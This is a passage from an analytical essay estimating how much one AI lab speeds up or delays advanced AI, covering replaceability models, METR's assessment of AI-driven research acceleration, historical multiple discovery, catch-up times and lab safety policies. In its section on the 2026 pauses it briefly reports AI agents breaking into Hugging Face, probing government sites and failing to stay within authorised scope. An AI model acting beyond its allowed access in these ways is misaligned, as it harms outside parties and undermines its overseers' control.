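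Investors matter even more for now, because labs fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News. If it had never existed, some of that money would have gone to OpenAI or Google and some would never have gone into AI. The money that would have stayed out of AI makes the company's effect larger than the models estimate, because its success added to everyone's resources. This matters most when comparing today with a world where the company never existed, since a company that closes now has already had most of this influence.

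The models also understate the delay when other labs depend on the leader. The earliest-date model holds the second lab's date fixed, but that lab may have been learning from the leader, in which case its date would slip too. In an example from ChinaTalk's article, Chinese labs gain about six months by following American labs. If all American labs held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The slip is smaller when only one American lab stops, and probably smaller for a close rival than for a distant one, since a lab only weeks behind has little time to copy anything.

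Accounting for a lab's safety work usually reduces the estimated delay from closing it, because the models count the lab as speeding up other developers even if it also slows them down. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in, which could mislead those companies about how much it matters for hiring. Still, if precautions that slow development spread this way, closing Anthropic would let its rivals drop some of them and go faster. The delay would then be smaller than the models predict, and advanced AI could even arrive sooner.

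Most work by the employees whom Anthropic has moved from capabilities to safety should not count in the lab's share s. The two kinds of work overlap, though, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful, and companies will pay more for it.

Neither model accounts for differences in what arrives. A capability could arrive on the same day from a developer that had tested its safeguards thoroughly or from one that had not. Anyone who thinks a developer's main contribution is to make AI safer will regard the change in date as only part of its effect.

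### What if AI does the research?

The largest omission may be AI's own contribution to research. Once AI systems do part of the work, a lab's research input depends on its models' quality as well as its staff and chips. Better algorithms produce better models, which find further improvements to the algorithms faster.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

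return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

With a return of one, each extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point better than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to speed up Anthropic's research by at least 15%.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but even a 9% gain would not make the loop sustain itself. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising.

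This conclusion depends on the estimates in the paper's main calculation. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate it cites, the return to research is 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But technical workers in a broader survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2–4% a point. Earlier research supports the paper's main result. According to the paper, studies by Erdil and colleagues, and by Eth and Davidson for the research group Forethought, found that progress in software does not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. Any runaway acceleration would therefore depend on AI systems doing research.

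METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published more direct evidence in November 2026. Its researchers used Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of ECI, the acceleration was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

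METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and that fully autonomous contributions were less important so far.

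The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

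The result is also surprisingly large. If algorithms had been producing two-fifths of progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have had to speed up more than threefold to double the overall rate. That may have happened, but the size of the required speedup is a reason to take the warnings about the index and the baseline seriously.

Anthropic's staff and chips were presumably growing too, so a doubling of pace doesn't mean that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident of this. Cunningham works at METR, so the paper and METR's assessment aren't fully independent, though they use different evidence.

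In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July 2026 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A single developer's effect on the arrival date depends heavily on whether AI speeds up research equally at every lab. Suppose the leader is 24 months from a threshold at the old pace, and its rival is 26 months away. If AI doubles the speed of both, they arrive after 12 and 13 months, and shutting down the leader delays arrival by one month. If AI makes the rival only 1.5 times faster, the rival arrives after 17.3 months, and shutting down the leader delays arrival by more than five months. A small lead can therefore become a large one if a lab keeps its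 best models for its own research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts a similar effect between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little, because the former can run more copies of the best models.

Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other labs. This might mean rivals have sped up less than Anthropic. But METR had data on Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably not on its rivals', so the comparison may favour Anthropic.

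In the shared-input model, suppose all the acceleration comes from better AI and the total number of researchers and chips stays constant. At λ = 0.5, closing a lab with a quarter of the input makes each stage of progress take 15% longer, including the faster stages near the end. The total time to the threshold is therefore also 15% longer, as in the original formula. The loop shortens the delay only by bringing the threshold closer. If it cuts the time remaining from 24 months to 12, the delay falls from 3.7 months to 1.9. But each month of delay then matters more, because AI would have gained more capability in that month.

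The loop may also spread unevenly across skills. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in everything that matters to the economy. Progress could also come in spurts if AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power in training. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the total falls by only 45%, and further work on that step can never cut it by more than half. One lab could therefore have a large effect on when a very strong AI programmer arrives but little effect on when an AI that can do most jobs does.

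Finally, if the leading lab closes, its rivals may gain what it has learned from AI about doing research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the information was commercially sensitive, so the company had a business reason to keep it private. But if he is right about the roadmap, secrecy helps keep rivals slower, and employees who moved to those rivals would take much of what they know with them. In the example above, a rival that learned enough to go from 1.5 to 2 times the old speed would arrive after 13 months instead of 17.3. Closing the leader would then delay arrival by one month instead of five.

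## What does past evidence show about how replaceable a lab is?

Using either model from the last section requires estimating how quickly other labs would do the missing lab's work. People have asked the same question about scientists since at least the early 19th century, usually whether a famous discovery would have been made anyway if its discoverer had died young. The record for AI is much shorter, but it includes the dates on which rivals matched each leading model.

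### Discoveries made twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors both existed. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and become inevitable once their preconditions are in place.

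Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and argued that independent discovery is the rule. He had found about 260 cases of it by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. The historian Brooke explains that when a discovery had only one discoverer, Merton believed others had been beaten to it. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who noted in 1949 that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors take them up. Hadamard might well have become a duplicate discoverer had he continued, but he would not appear on any list of them.

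Lists like these can't show how often someone else would have made a discovery if the first discoverer hadn't, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made and those that everybody missed. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) identifies part of this problem. Merton wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, and that if few people are working on it, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable" for some time. He also thought that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of less gifted scientists.

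The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists into 1,546 cases. Kelly reports that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this as evidence that discoveries are inevitable, but the pattern also implies that people miss many possible discoveries. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, nobody finds 37% of them, one person finds another 37%, and two or more people find the remaining 26%.

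The effect of removing one lab therefore depends on how hard all the labs are looking. Suppose five equal labs together would make a certain kind of discovery once on average. Closing one lab raises the chance that nobody makes it from 37% to 45%. If the labs try hard enough that each would make it once on average, closing one raises that chance only from 0.7% to 1.8%. So a lab should be much easier to replace when all its competitors share its goal than when it is pursuing an odd idea that few others take seriously.

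The Second World War was a good test of how replaceable a lab is, because secrecy stopped nuclear research teams from copying each other. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently worked out the same formula for the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. A seventh, in Japan, came close. But Kelly reports that only two of the six used the formula in their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory. One of the two went on to build a bomb. So it was easy to replace the idea but not the team that turned it into a working device.

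### How often does someone else get there?

More recently, researchers have tried to measure what share of all discoveries are duplicated. Clancy reviews their studies in *How common is independent discovery?*, and most of the rates are low.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers normally submit their results to a shared database before publishing, and the database keeps them confidential until publication. These records let Hill and Stein see when two teams had independently been working on the same protein or a closely related one, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

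Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite side by side, reasoning that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed, or less than 0.1% of papers. The true rate must be higher, because his method counts a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers with available full text cite both. But Clancy calculates that even if only one paper in 100 met these conditions, the rate would still be well below Hill and Stein's.

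Survey evidence is consistent with these low rates. When Warren Hagstrom asked American academics in 1966 whether someone had ever beaten them to a result, 63% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. Scientists work on many projects, so most can be beaten at least once even if the risk on each project is small.

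Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a missing discovery would stay missing. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. For an important discovery, he suggests the yearly chance might be 10%, which leaves a 12% chance that it is still missing by then. The evidence suggests that important work attracts more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins got almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had worked on received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

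Even the higher rate is far too low to support the claims people make about AI. At 10% a year, the median wait for a replacement is six and a half years. If closing a leading lab would delay a capability by only three months, its rivals must have roughly a 94% chance of reaching it in any given year. That is possible, since few technological goals have had as much money behind them, and every lab can see what the others are aiming for. Inventors chasing the same goal often finish close together. Kelly cites a study of American patent disputes in which both sides had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases and within a year in 70%. But inventors who finish five years apart are less likely to end up in a dispute, so the study overstates how close such races usually are.

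Clancy thinks the least replaceable discoveries are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. Closing a lab today would probably do little to delay a capability that all its competitors are working towards, but it would cause a longer delay if the lab was the only one trying a method that looked unpromising but would have worked.

Isolation also makes replacement less likely. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did much less work than expected for their numbers in fields that Soviet mathematicians had developed. Persi Diaconis of Harvard said a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. When groups can't learn from each other,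 they seem to move in different directions instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. AI labs are far less isolated, but the more they keep to themselves, the more unique knowledge could be lost if one closed.

### When a leading scientist dies

None of these studies removes anyone from a field, but *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes close by studying early deaths. It starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

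The economists found the subfields in which each scientist had been working with an algorithm that grouped papers by subject matter, without using coauthorship. They matched these subfields with similar ones whose stars had survived, and compared how the number of articles in each group changed after the death. This should remove any trend that affects both groups, such as growth in medical research funding.

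The star's former collaborators published less in the subfield afterwards, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version of Azoulay and colleagues' study. Most of these other scientists came from outside the subfield and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep newcomers out. They think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field.

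If AI worked the same way, closing a leading lab might do the field little harm and might even encourage people to try something better. The lab's own line of research would shrink, though, and others would replace it with different work.

However, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where a few large teams do all the research because the equipment is so expensive. Frontier AI fits that description much better than medical research does. A biologist can move into a new subfield with one grant, but a new company at the AI frontier needs many thousands of chips, so a lab's replacements would mostly be other existing labs. The study also counts papers and citations, so it can't show whether a death made any particular discovery come sooner or later.

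### How quickly have AI labs matched each other?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. No Chinese model beat GPT-4 for 14 months. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and no lead lasted 100 days.

But these are changes of model, and the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 then led for 98 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row. Going by the scores Epoch lists, OpenAI had the best released model for all but about six weeks between mid-September 2024 and the end of June 2026. Google led for the other six weeks, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3 Pro. (This leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which might have led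 for about two weeks in April 2026.)

To see how replaceable a company is, it is more useful to ask how long another company took to reach the same score:

| Leading model | Release | First equal from another company | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
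| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 0.3 points short | 47 days |

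After GPT-4, the median wait is 84 days. If each lab had worked alone, removing OpenAI would have delayed most new scores by about three months. Removing Anthropic would have barely changed when new scores were first reached after the summer of 2024, because OpenAI or Google reached nearly all of them first.

These waits are approximate. Epoch ranks models by its best estimate of each score, with no minimum margin for a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also uses release dates rather than announcement dates. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, although the released version may have differed from the announced one. xAI took 201 days to match o3 if counted from the announcement, compared with 84 days from the release.

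Rivals have also copied specific breakthroughs quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek followed with R1 after 130 days, xAI with Grok 3 mini after 160 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 165. Academics with far fewer resources than Google DeepMind nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months.

### Why quick matching doesn't prove that a lab is replaceable

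All these rivals knew that the leader had succeeded. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others can shift effort to it from other work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister ran the first.

Suppose a rival matches a new kind of model after four months. If the rival was already working on the same idea and would have finished at the same time anyway, the leader made the capability arrive four months earlier. If the rival started only because the leader succeeded, and would otherwise have started a year later, the leader made it arrive 16 months earlier. The observed gap is four months in both cases.

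The wait for a rival to catch up therefore usually understates the leader's effect, and nobody can tell by how much without knowing what rivals were already doing. For reasoning models, there is some evidence that rivals were already pursuing the idea. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-mini, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, and it was already training models to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. But it may have spent much more on this after OpenAI's results showed how well the approach could work.

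Google's AlphaFold 2 is harder to interpret. Biologists had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for decades, so they already knew the problem was worth solving. Google showed that a neural network could solve it to a high standard, and the academics then knew roughly what kind of system to build. Without that example, they might have needed several more years, or they might have been close already.

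The wartime nuclear teams are better evidence of replaceability than any of the AI examples, because secrecy kept the teams from following each other's results. No comparable case exists among today's AI labs, which watch each other's releases closely.

### Did ChatGPT speed up the whole industry?

ChatGPT is the strongest evidence for the view that one company can speed up the others. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Baidu presented a Chinese chatbot in March. Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion to $47.5 billion in the financial year after the launch. ChatGPT may also be why DeepSeek went into language models, as a source quoted in *The Imitation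 Trap* believes.

ChatGPT's technology was not far ahead of what others had. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, and Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. ChatGPT ran on a model from OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI discovered that a huge number of people wanted to use such a model, and few people had foreseen how important that would be. Google had good reasons to keep waiting, since it had more to lose from a chatbot that made things up.

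It is much harder to say how far ChatGPT advanced the capabilities of later models. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT can't have made it any better. Epoch's index doesn't cover models from before 2023, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after the launch. It does show progress accelerating from April 2024, about 16 months after the launch, which is a plausible time for investors to put up money and for labs to buy chips and train models with them. But much of the faster progress also came from the labs' new reasoning models, which OpenAI might have developed even without ChatGPT.

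ChatGPT's effect on AI progress depends on how soon the investment boom would have started without it. As a rough calculation, we can generously assume that the boom caused the entire increase from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If the boom had started a year later without ChatGPT, the frontier would now be about seven points lower, which is five or six months of progress at the faster rate. If another company had released an equally popular chatbot within three months, the difference would be only about six weeks. A delay of several years seems unlikely because Google and Anthropic both had the technology, but there is no way to tell whether the delay would have been closer to three months or a year.

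The growth of training compute slightly weakens the case that ChatGPT sped up AI development. Compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year since about 2010, well before ChatGPT. But keeping up that pace meant spending several times more every year or two, and by 2023 the next training runs were expensive enough that companies needed a convincing reason to pay for them. ChatGPT may have mattered mainly by keeping an existing trend going.

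The case shows how large an effect one company can have when it reveals demand that others had missed. But investors now know that people will pay for chatbots and coding assistants, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if one of several companies already selling them were removed.

### What the 2026 pauses can tell us

The interruptions of 2026 bear more directly on what happens when a leading lab stops. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the company Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It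 then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the most recent case.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models that autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Google's new Gemini models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not stop for long. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after the first pause, and by late November ARC Prize had tested its newer GPT-6.2.

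Those rivals had probably been developing their autumn models since well before OpenAI's pauses and would presumably have released them anyway, so the releases are weak evidence that rivals quickly fill a gap. A pause can change what a competitor trains next, but the results would appear months later.

The effect would also be too small to detect in the ECI. At 15.5 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.6 points in two weeks and 1.8 in six, while the 90% interval for a single model is far wider (158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro). The index could not have reliably shown even a two-week stop by every lab in the world. The loss from a partial pause at one lab should be much smaller, perhaps a few days of progress if the shared-input model is roughly right.

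Other changes at the same time also make the effect of OpenAI's pauses hard to isolate. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers August to October 2026, the same months as the pauses. AI assistance may explain most of that acceleration, so comparing only release dates could overstate how much Anthropic gained from its rival's absence. Anthropic also paused some of its own riskier training that summer after incidents involving its models, so OpenAI's rivals are not a clean comparison group. Chinese labs are no better as a comparison, because chip restrictions tightened that autumn.

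OpenAI paused because its agents had done something alarming, which is more likely to happen when a lab's models have just become much more capable. A lab that pauses may therefore be unusually far ahead, and its rivals may look slow to catch up for that reason alone. The pauses also provide almost no evidence about a permanent closure, because everyone expected OpenAI to resume, so its staff had little reason to leave and its investors had little reason to move their money.

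Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 permanent departures, many of them sudden, and compared them with a matched group. The evidence for AI consists of three or four short interruptions, with no comparison group. Anthropic's postponement is the longest, but the company's next pretraining run was not due to start until January 2027, so no released model could show the effect yet.

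## How do developers and their critics judge a single lab's effect?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained why they keep building more advanced AI, but neither explanation includes an estimate of how much later it would arrive without them. Their critics rarely give a number either. The few existing estimates are individuals' guesses, which range from a few days' difference for one researcher's work to about a year's difference if two labs stopped.

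### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused companies at the frontier. This is a good reason to build the technology only if Anthropic does little to speed up its arrival and makes it safer. The company has written far more about safety than about its effect on speed.

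Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of how a developer judges its own effect. The policy, which took effect on 24 February, sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise because the danger to society depends on all developers. If one paused while the others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

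The company had other reasons too. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, and that governments had acted slowly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy always let Anthropic withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause even if others did not.

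The claim that one more careful lab adds little speed is harder to defend once it includes the lab's effect on other companies, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first safety policy. If its example can change rivals' safety rules that quickly, it can presumably change their budgets and release schedules too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that if Chinese labs were close behind, American companies would feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip safety measures. A close American rival such as Anthropic should put the same pressure on OpenAI and Google.

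If distilling Claude has helped Chinese firms as much as Anthropic fears, Claude has sped up companies whose safety practices worry Anthropic. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. Amodei has admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, though he did not say by how much.

The phrase "coming regardless" also doesn't specify when. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI reached the same capability three months later, powerful AI would still have come, but people would have had three more months to prepare. The time rivals have taken to catch up in the past suggests that if a leading American lab stopped, the delay would be about three months, so Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a claim that the delay would be small. The company could add that having a careful developer in the lead is worth more than a short delay, but that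 depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which nobody has measured conclusively.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a pause

Anthropic still promises to pause in some cases, mainly when it is well ahead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Until it can, it will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".

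Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant", but it does define "highly capable". In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Now a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained pace reached without much help from AI, provided that automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration seems likely. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 is close to this second threshold, but the range around the estimate is wide.

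In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed at its usual speed. The threshold therefore depends on how fast capabilities grow, rather than how fast they would have grown without a given lab, so a lab could bring advanced AI forward by a long time without ever meeting it.

The condition about competitors may be even harder to meet. After GPT-4, other companies took between 23 and 103 days to match or nearly match each of eight leading models. None of those leads would have met the condition if "soon" means within six months, though five would have if it means within two. The company would also need its evidence in advance, when it can only guess what rivals are training.

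When the rule does apply, following it achieves much of the delay that one lab can cause alone in the earliest-date model. If Anthropic is five months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant, it could pause for three months. That would delay the first arrival by three months, compared with five for a complete stop.

Anthropic also promises to delay its models if all competitors at this level can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show this. These are minimum commitments, though. In an April note, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

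### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and with several labs so close together, it would struggle to tell which one was about to succeed.

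Keeping the promise would probably not delay AGI. In the shared-input model, a lab that hands its staff and chips to the leader doesn't reduce the total amount of either. Keeping the promise might still make AGI safer, because the leader would have one fewer rival to worry about.

In April 2025, OpenAI took much the same view of rivals as Anthropic does now. In its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI treated the rival's release as given, although the rival may have hurried because of OpenAI. The company has since said that it will rewrite its safety rules.

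### The critics' case

Critics mostly argue that a leading lab speeds up everyone else. They say its products bring in investors and its releases force competitors to hurry. Employees also take what they have learned to other companies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an example of how staff spread a method. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 under Amodei, who persuaded him to use real human ratings from the start. Amodei later helped found Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who started a larger OpenAI team to apply the method to language models, left for DeepMind. Amodei and Irving might have done similar work elsewhere if OpenAI had never existed, but they would not have had OpenAI's results to build on.

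Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that valuable technologies do not always get developed. She points out that many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an organised worldwide agreement. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. None of her examples attracted anything like today's investment in AI, so they are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely with AI.

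Grace also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world "a year(?) later". Yudkowsky meant this as a reason for despair, but a year would be a large effect for two labs. Grace argues that public opinion and politics can change a lot in that time, as opinion did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. Yudkowsky's guess is out of date, because rivals now match each other much faster, and it leaves out what OpenAI would do.

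Anthropic's fear that a lab that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research is also open to question. In one of Grace's models, two labs divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each lab's safety work is half as useful to the other lab as to itself. Without safety work, AI has a 7% chance of causing catastrophe and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts all its effort into capabilities, the first lab still does best by putting all its effort into safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but its research makes the likely winner's AI safer. Anthropic could object that the rival might ignore the research, or that researchers need frontier models to do it. Grace says the model is flawed in many ways and the answer depends on the numbers used.

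### One researcher's estimate of his own effect

In early 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Christiano published a defence of his RLHF work. Much later, he added a footnote estimating how much he had sped up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

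The original essay had already given two main reasons for thinking the effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. His estimate is better than just saying that someone else would have developed it, because it counts the time until they did. He also thought that holding back would leave unused potential for companies to exploit faster later, which would remove most of the benefit of a delay. The growing-input calculation, in which early delays set progress back less than late ones, partly supports him.

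In the comments on the essay, a critic argued that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, which he thought had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He also noted that the only other lab with its own RLHF system by then was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that the chat format and free access mattered more, and that by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, people would have noticed how good language models were. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but others blamed careless training, so the example is weak evidence for his view.

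They agreed more once they discussed totals. The critic put yearly investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought such an increase for one year would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. Similarly, in the shared-input model, 2–5% more input for a year produces about four to nine extra days of progress at λ = 0.5. Christiano put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and that ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

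| Whose effect | Who estimated it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
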